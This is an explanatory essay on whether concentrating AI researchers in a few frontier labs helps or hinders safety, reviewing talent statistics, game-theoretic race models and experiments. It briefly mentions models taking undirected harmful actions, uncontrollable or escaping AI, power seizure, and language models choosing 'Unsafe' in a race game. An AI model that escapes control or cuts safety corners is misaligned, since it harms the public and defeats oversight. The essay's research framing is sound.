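# Whether Concentrating AI Talent in a Few Labs Helps or Hinders Safety

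## What concentration of AI talent means and why people disagree about it

A few companies build the most capable AI systems and employ many of the people who know how to build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a handful of Chinese developers compete for the same researchers and often hire them from one another. People who worry about the harm AI could do disagree about whether this concentration is good. Some think a field with few employers is easier to slow down, secure and regulate by agreement. Others think it leaves too few capable people outside the companies to catch their mistakes, and makes the consequences of each company's mistakes greater.

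### The terms

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There is no official list of frontier labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has no formal criteria for including companies in its database, but it prioritises those with models near the frontier or with large sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates who uses the world's AI chips, covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Adding the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would nearly double the list.

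AI talent means the researchers and engineers who can advance frontier models or examine them competently. It includes a government tester who has never trained a model but could find a dangerous flaw in one. The number of such people depends almost entirely on how much skill the definition requires. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writing in early 2025 relayed an accomplished technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and added that the number had since grown. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" for the United States alone, including specialists in bioinformatics and image processing. The largest figure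 is more than 2,000 times the smallest, so a claim that "most" AI talent works in the labs means little without a definition.

A company's total headcount is a poor measure of its AI talent. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, but many of the new employees probably sell software. Epoch AI read OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements and found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both companies.

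Safety here mainly means preventing large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or a developer losing the ability to stop its own system. The companies themselves treat the second possibility as real. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the prospectus's list of 88 risk factors begins with a warning that the company's models may take harmful actions nobody directed. Bias, privacy and job losses matter too, but the best number of labs for addressing those problems could well be different.

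Concentration of talent is also easy to confuse with three other things.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimated that the five best-resourced developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A lab can rent chips from a competitor, as Anthropic has done with an entire data centre belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI), but it cannot rent a competitor's research team in the same way.

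Market share is another measure of concentration. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment, found more authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, working in China (41%) than in the United States (34%).

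Far fewer people can control a lab than work there. According to Mint, Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of the seven can decide an ordinary question. Doubling the research staff would not change this arrangement.

### How concentrated the talent is

The best long-run figures come from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It identifies AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions. The top tenth of hiring firms hired 55.8% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became much more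 concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring. The leading firms also changed more often in AI hiring. In the United States, 72.6% of the most central firms for AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other hiring.

That study provides little information about frontier labs specifically. Its ten most central American firms include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, which suggests that its keywords also capture much ordinary corporate data science. The data end in 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still small. Li and colleagues tracked only moves between firms, so they did not count professors who joined labs or engineers who left labs for regulators.

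Nolan's figures are more recent and more relevant. They come from Zeki Data, a commercial vendor, which compiled public information in August 2026 on research scientists, research engineers and similar staff, excluding managers, executives and salespeople. Since 2022, research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by about 23% a year. Headcount in these roles grew by 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, the last two from much smaller bases. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% in about three years. Within the industry, then, people have been spreading out from one dominant employer to several. Zeki may undercount because it relies on public information, and its count of 20,900 people at ten companies does not show what fraction of all capable people work there.

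Other measures give different results. By Stanford HAI's count, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. But training a large model takes money and chips as well as skill, so this count overstates how concentrated skill is in companies. A professor may be able to examine a model that she could never afford to train. Conference authorship understates the concentration. In the Carnegie Endowment ranking of institutions by NeurIPS authors, Google was first in 2022 and Peking University was first in 2025. Some of that change is probably due to DeepMind tightening its publication rules in between, since researchers who aren't allowed to publish aren't counted.

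### The number of contenders and the outside share

These statistics don't separate the number of contenders from the outside share, which matter for safety in different ways. The number of contenders is how many frontier labs share the talent that developers employ. The outside share is the proportion of all AI talent that works for no frontier lab, namely academics, officials, and the staff of outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are organizations independent of the developer that test models or review a lab's safety claims.

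Suppose the world has exactly 1,000 people who qualify as AI talent, and consider three ways of placing them.

| Where the 1,000 work | Number of contenders | Outside share | Share held by the three largest labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs of 300, with 100 people outside | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Nine labs of 100, with 100 people outside | 9 | 10% | 30% |
| Three labs of 200, with 400 people outside | 3 | 40% | 60% |

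Splitting three labs of 300 people into nine labs of 100 triples the number of contenders without adding anyone outside the labs. If 100 people leave each of the three original labs instead, the number of outsiders quadruples, but there are still three contenders. Both changes lower the figure in the last column, which is the kind of figure people usually cite when they say talent is concentrated.

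The same top-three share can even describe two quite different distributions of talent. If three labs have 200 people each and 400 people work outside them, the top three labs have 60% of the talent. The top three also have 60% if there are six labs, three with 200 people each and three with 100 each, and only 100 people work outside them. The second case has twice as many labs and a quarter as many people outside them.

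Lab size follows from the other two numbers. If the labs are equal in size, each lab's headcount is the total number of people times one minus the outside share, divided by the number of contenders: 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 3 = 300. Lab size therefore shrinks in both comparisons, and a lab of 100 might find it harder to spare people for a safety team than a lab of 300, whatever made it smaller.

Counting labs can mislead because labs differ in size. If one lab had 700 people and two others had 100 each, the count would be three. Economists often correct for this by dividing one by the sum of the squares of each lab's share of the total staff, which here gives an effective number of about 1.6 labs.

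Career moves show how loosely the two quantities are connected. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, neither quantity changed. Such moves are common; Nolan reports that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. David Silver instead left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a possible additional contender. Until his company reaches the frontier, he counts in the outside share by definition, although he is not checking anybody's models. The outside share is therefore an upper limit on the number of people available for scrutiny, and the true number may be much lower.

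People confuse the number of competing labs with the share of talent outside them partly because the same complaint covers both. Heath's *The AI frontier is closing* reports concern at a meeting of researchers in San Francisco that too much talent, computing power and data was pooling inside a few closed labs. "Few" refers to the number of labs, and "inside" refers to how much of the talent they hold.

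### The two cases

Most of the case for concentration concerns the number of contenders.

Fewer labs may mean less racing, because a lab with fewer rivals has less reason to fear being overtaken and cut corners on safety, though formal models of races do not all agree. This pressure is visible in what labs tell investors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as ruling out unilaterally slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research.

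Agreement should be easier too, since three labs form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while nine labs form 36. Fewer labs also means fewer places from which someone could steal a model, although a thief who gets into one of three labs may come away with more. And a good safety habit adopted at one of three labs has to spread to only two others. That spread depends on people moving between labs, which they do. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier as closer to one tightly connected ecosystem than to a set of isolated rivals.

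The case against concentration depends more heavily on the share of talent outside the labs. With few capable outsiders, a lab's claims about its own models go largely unchecked. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, add that the labs draw professors and students out of universities, so society loses the expertise it needs to govern the labs. Pay explains much of why people join them. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Evaluators and ministries hiring from the same pool have to find people willing to turn down that kind of money.

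Having more researchers outside the labs would not be enough on its own, since 100 with extensive access might achieve more than 400 with none. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI warns that such opacity limits what outside researchers can verify.

Two further objections to concentration do depend on the number of leading labs. If three labs do nearly all the frontier work, a bad decision at one affects about a third of it, compared with a ninth if there were nine labs. Researchers in a few places may also come to think alike and overlook the same danger. This second worry also depends on the share of talent outside the labs, because academics have traditionally pursued questions that companies ignore. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies in which the range of tasks and methods in AI research narrowed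 as industry's presence grew. Having more labs would not necessarily solve the problem, because researchers who move between labs spread mistaken assumptions as readily as good safety habits. Nine labs that keep hiring each other's staff could share blind spots as thoroughly as three.

A person can therefore accept much of both cases without contradiction. Someone who fears both racing and unchecked labs might prefer three labs of 200 people each, with 400 people outside, to either of the other arrangements. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether the benefits of having few contenders outweigh the higher stakes and the possible sameness of thought, and whether anyone could enlarge the outside share without creating new contenders. Even a single project that merged a country's frontier development into one organisation would settle only the number of contenders. Its designers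 would still have to decide how many capable people to leave outside it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody can test any of this directly. A proper test would compare many similar worlds, some with three labs and others with nine, vary the outside share separately, and count the disasters. There is only one world, and the large-scale harms at issue are rare or have not yet happened. A before-and-after comparison would not work either, because too much has changed at once. Since 2022, the labs have multiplied their research staff, while the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year by Stanford HAI's figures and the models have become far more capable. If serious incidents became more common over those years, nobody could say how much of the rise was due to where researchers work.

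The available evidence is indirect. Formal models can vary the number of competitors while holding everything else fixed, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions about the labs. Experiments and simulation games replace those assumptions with real people, who have little at stake. The stakes were real in a handful of historical cases, mostly involving nuclear weapons. The conduct of today's labs and the record of thefts and leaks are evidence about the relevant organisations, but they cover a short period and much of the detail is confidential.

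Publication and career data are the most plentiful evidence. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* (2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records, and *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows 150,000 computer scientists. The second study comes close to an experiment by comparing authors whose papers a leading conference accepted with similar researchers. Such data cover jobs, pay, papers and patents. Drawing conclusions about safety from them requires a further argument about what researchers now in the labs would have found if they had worked outside, and whether a lab would have listened.

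## What formal models say about the number of competing labs

Several economists and philosophers have written small mathematical models of a race to build powerful AI. In each model, a few labs choose how careful to be, knowing that care slows them down, and the modeller works out which choices they settle on. The models differ on whether extra labs add danger, mostly because the modellers make different assumptions about what a new lab brings to the race and how its mistakes relate to the other labs' mistakes.

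### A race in which only the winner matters

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome, and it works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

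The maximum μ measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ = 1, the least able team can match the most able one by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. If μ = 6, capabilities range over six points, but dropping every precaution still adds only one.

Unlike a neutral observer, teams also care who wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind losing to a rival that builds safe AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

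Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so it gains εse/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

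s = μ / (en),

or at s = 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With e = 1 and μ = 1 it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The gain from cutting a corner is the same however many rivals a team has. The loss shrinks as rivals multiply, because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and it wins less often.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the safest the leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Adding teams narrows the typical lead. At e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk with n teams is 1 −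 1/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

The third case is private knowledge, in which each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the risk of disaster in all three cases, with two teams and with five.

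| Enmity and importance of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 6 | 0% → 0% | 2.1% → 0.5% | 8.1% → 18.7% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one cell, under private knowledge with μ = 6. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.5, the bottom quarter of the range. With five teams the cut-off rises to 3, so half of all possible teams would cut corners. But the most capable team wins, so a corner-cutter can win only if every team is below the cut-off. The probability of that is (1/4)², or about 6%, with two teams and (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, with five. A corner-cutter that wins among five teams is also likely to take less risk, because its capability is likely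 to be a larger fraction of the cut-off. At μ = 1, extra teams raise the risk, because every possible team is already below the cut-off and more rivals make each one cut more corners. With e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two when μ exceeds about 3.8.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that merging teams would usually help. Dividing them would help only in special circumstances, and only if the divided teams forgot one another's capabilities. Labs that constantly hire each other's staff are unlikely to forget, and in the bottom row, where every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the risk more than doubles.

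A bigger limitation for the question of talent is that the model doesn't hold total capability fixed when the number of teams changes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets capability as talent, money and other resources. On that reading, going from two teams to five adds three teams' worth of talent without taking any from the original two, whereas splitting three labs of 300 researchers into nine labs of 100 keeps the total number of researchers the same.

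### Dividing a fixed pool of researchers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to modeling that change by holding the industry's total resources fixed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but slows arrival. When more firms share the same pool, they put more of it into speed, so development goes faster and AGI is more dangerous if a firm achieves it. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

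The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer firms than this. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Two of the three authors teach at Harris, a policy school.

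In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, firms can put the extra resources into safety as well as speed, which can make the outcome safer, while above it the extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. If the resources are researchers, a visa programme that added 50 people to every lab could improve safety in a field of three labs and reduce it in a field of nine.

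In the short run, researchers are mostly like this pool. Training a frontier researcher takes years, many of them could do either kind of work, and any hour they spend on speed is not spent on safety. The model would fit a sudden break-up of existing labs quite well.

The fit gets worse over several years, partly because the pool of researchers isn't fixed. A new lab can recruit from universities as well as from its rivals. Such a lab adds a competitor and also reduces the share of researchers outside the labs. Many labs can also use the same safety finding, which isn't true of most resources. If nine small safety teams publish their findings, each lab benefits from all nine, although the teams may waste effort repeating each other's work. Researchers also care what they work on. Someone who joined a lab to make its models safe might resign if her manager moved her to a project for making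 them faster.

The fixed-pool model complicates the case for having more experts outside the labs. It treats moving 100 researchers out of each of three labs only as a cut in each firm's resources. AGI then arrives later, but with so few firms it may be more dangerous when it does, because the labs do less safety work without those researchers. The model leaves out anything the researchers might discover elsewhere.

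### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Polborn, one of the three co-authors, had reached a nearly opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each of N players decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if any player exceeds a hidden danger level, which is the same for everyone, all of them lose everything.

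The least cautious player alone determines the danger, so the others gain nothing from being more cautious. All players therefore end up equally cautious, at a level that depends on the player keenest to win. Fear of triggering the catastrophe stops that player from reducing caution further. This fear hardly changes with the number of rivals, since being wiped out is equally bad however many there are. The temptation to reduce caution weakens with more rivals, because a small advantage is then less likely to decide who wins. With N players, the benefit of reducing caution is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is largest at N = 2 and shrinks as N grows.

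In Polborn's worked example, the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)].

Here π is the value of winning, on a scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 1, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the stronger player. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the probability of catastrophe is 42% for two players, 32% for five and 21% for ten. A single developer would be safer than any of these, but the pattern suggests that merging ten labs into two could be a mistake even if merging them into one would not be.

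Polborn acknowledges a weakness in this result, which is that complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too. The figures assume that the players coordinate on the safest equilibrium, which may be harder for ten labs than for two. Restraint in this model reduces only a player's competitive strength, whereas in the 2026 model safety uses up resources that a firm could have put into speed. I think the 2026 assumption is realistic when safety means staff and computing time, and less so when it means declining to give a model access to the internet.

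### How much faster labs go when they race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the speed of a race between AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab.

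In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to race at that speed. He calls the inputs illustrative. He then calculates that a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the chance starts at 25% instead, the rule cuts it to 3.8%.

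A racing lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival helps, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. Both terms grow with N. With more labs, each one's research makes up a smaller part of the total danger, so slowing down alone achieves less, and each lab has more rivals to win the prize from. The threshold is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

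Those figures are based on the assumption that an extra lab adds no danger of its own if every lab keeps the same pace. Gan also models the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Each lab may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five. In both versions, a new lab brings its own computing power, as a new team does in Armstrong's model, so neither version describes splitting an existing workforce among more labs.

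The number of labs also affects whether restraint spreads. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. For small amounts of restraint, rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. It rises to three times with three labs and 63 times with nine. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the fixed-pool model, in which competitors also slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so.

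Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common-rule pace without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take account of all the danger it was adding. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that publication also reaches foreign rivals, whom his model omits. But researchers who change employers take some of what they know with them, so free movement between labs may produce a weak form of this effect. Long non-compete agreements would weaken it further.

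### Is each lab a separate chance of disaster?

Some supporters of a single project make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on how projects respond to each other. Every project that builds a very powerful AI might get it fatally wrong, so fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. If each project has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of n projects does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that chance is about 14% with three projects and 40% with ten.

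The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the strong assumption that labs fail independently. Their failures may be correlated, because labs that share methods, people or suppliers can make the same mistake. If every lab would make exactly the same fatal mistake, the risk stays at 5% even with ten labs. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 3% chance of a flaw common to all labs, and each lab's own separate flaws bring its total risk to 5%. The combined risk is then about 9% for three labs and about 21% for ten. Polborn's result depends on the extreme case of fully correlated failure, since all his players face the same hidden danger level and an extra player at the same level adds no risk.

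By this calculation, a large number of labs is therefore less dangerous if the labs are similar. But similarity also removes much of the benefit of having several labs, because none of them is likely to notice what the others have missed.

Each lab's 5% chance of failure may also change with the number of labs. Most of the racing models suggest it rises with more competitors, while Polborn's suggests it falls. If it fell to 1.5% with ten labs, they would be no more dangerous than three labs at 5%. A merged project could also be worse run than the labs it replaced, and at a 15% chance of failure it would be slightly more dangerous than three separate labs at 5%.

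It is also unclear why anyone should measure risk by counting labs. The danger comes from building and using particular models, so one lab that trains ten frontier models takes as many risks as ten labs that train one each. Merging labs reduces the number of risks only if the merged lab trains fewer dangerous models than the separate labs would have.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that a single failure is enough to cause disaster. That seems right for an AI that nobody can stop once it escapes. But if the other labs' working systems could contain it, disaster might require two failures at about the same time. With three independent labs at 5% each, the chance of two or more failures is 0.7%. People therefore have more reason to take the separate-chances argument seriously if they expect attack to be much easier than defence. Expecting the reverse is a reason to want several capable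 labs.

### Similar technologies and waiting for rivals

Similarity affects both how labs fail and how they behave. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI now or test it privately first and release it later. The technology may be unsafe. A firm that releases early gains a larger market share, and everyone learns whether its product is safe.

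Early release can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the other does or may. Choi and his co-authors find this more likely when the two technologies are similar. Being first is valuable mainly if the rival's product is also safe, since an unsafe product would have to leave the market anyway. Suppose each product has an 80% chance of being safe. Both are safe 64% of the time if their risks are independent, but 80% of the time if the products are always either both safe or both unsafe, so in the second case a firm more often has a real competitor to beat.

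But similarity also gives each firm a reason to wait. If its rival releases a nearly identical product first, a firm can learn whether its own is safe without releasing it. When private testing is unreliable, both firms may hold back in the hope that the other will go first. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms release too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe. As the risk rises, they begin to wait for each other, and eventually neither releases in the first period, even if they coordinate.

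The model always has two firms, so its results don't directly apply to three or nine. In the model, a firm can also withdraw an unsafe product before the product does further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than a system its developer can no longer control.

### Whether labs should know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy can do harm. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would agree, without a government forcing them, to pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up).

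Each firm can develop its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change that speed at any moment. Safety advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

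If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the risk from racing is below the first value, both firms race and pacing does not last. If the risk is above the second value, each firm does better by slowing down whatever its rival does, so always racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 1.

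So in this model, the pace of development is easier to control when the technology is more dangerous. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found something similar in a model where developers copy whichever strategies work best. When the race is short and cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, safe behaviour takes over only if consistent corner-cutting carries more than a 78% chance of a ruinous setback. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. They report that their results hold for several developers as well as for two. Both models depend on labs knowing how large the danger is. A lab that underestimates it will race when it would be better off slowing down.

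Secrecy matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. If a firm's new models stay hidden until release, a firm that breaks its promise to go slowly can build a lead before its rival notices. When the maximum possible risk is below the upper value, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

The two results about information are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close behind only adds pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and need to know whether the other has sped up. A lab that reveals the capability of its best internal model shows rivals both how close it is and whether it has sped up. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if labs already have an understanding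 that they will go slowly, and more likely to do harm otherwise. Labs can probably watch each other more easily when there are fewer of them, though a two-firm model can't be used to estimate how much harder a third firm would make it.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, labs cause disasters by knowingly taking risks. In Armstrong's model, teams know exactly how safe they are, and complete precautions always work. Real developers can also cause disasters by overlooking a flaw that an outsider might have found. None of the racing models includes an outside evaluator, so none can show what happens when the share of talent outside the labs grows or shrinks.

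A small change to Armstrong's model shows why that matters. Let the chance of a safe outcome be s × q, where q is the chance that nobody has missed a fatal flaw. Suppose that merging several labs raises s from 0.80 to 0.90 by reducing racing, but the merged project hires so many of the available reviewers that q falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The chance of a safe outcome then drops from 76% to 72%. These numbers are invented, and a merger that left the reviewers in place would look much better. But if the model leaves out q, the merger appears to improve safety in either case.

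The models also treat each lab as a single decision-maker, with no employees who might object to a risky release or leave for a competitor. The modeled labs usually don't differ in size or experience.

The models also omit what the winner might do with its success. Gan's model excludes all losses beyond the labs' own stakes. In Armstrong's model, a lone team has no competitors, so it takes every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. If that team then used a perfectly functioning AI to seize control of a country, the result would still count as a success in the model.

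## What laboratory experiments and simulation games show

Formal models assume that each lab makes its best choice. Experimenters can watch what people do under similar incentives, although the participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for a few pounds. The experiment closest to an AI race always had two players, so it is evidence about how people react to a rival, not about how many labs there should be. Experiments on price-fixing provide better evidence on that question.

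### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online volunteers each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

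Only a winning or tied company could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half its rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their gambling choices did not significantly predict how often they did so.

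The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who makes that one move has a 10% chance of a setback and expects to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. With a 60% maximum, the expected earnings are about 103 units. Players in both groups therefore had almost the same incentive to choose Unsafe at least once.

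Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, in which players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the multiplier is about 1.3 for a player who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

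The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The expected pattern appears only when the researchers let the effect of race position depend on what both players had just done, and then mainly among players who had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

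They also simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies, much as in Han and colleagues' earlier model. When success strongly influences copying, Unsafe play dominates at a 60% maximum and Safe play at 90%. The volunteers did not switch in this way. The simulation matched their behaviour only when success had very little influence and random changes of strategy were more common. The sharp danger thresholds in the earlier model may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave.

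Nobody in the experiment played alone, so it can't show how much having a rival adds to risk-taking, let alone what a third company would do. If people copy risky moves, more labs would mean more chances for one of them to start taking risks. But a player might react much less to one risk-taker among eight rivals than to a sole rival who takes risks. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt everyone.

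### Language models in larger races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Their group includes both researchers who ran the human experiment. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

The researchers then extended the game to three, four and five companies, with copies of a single model playing all of them. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the number of companies increased.

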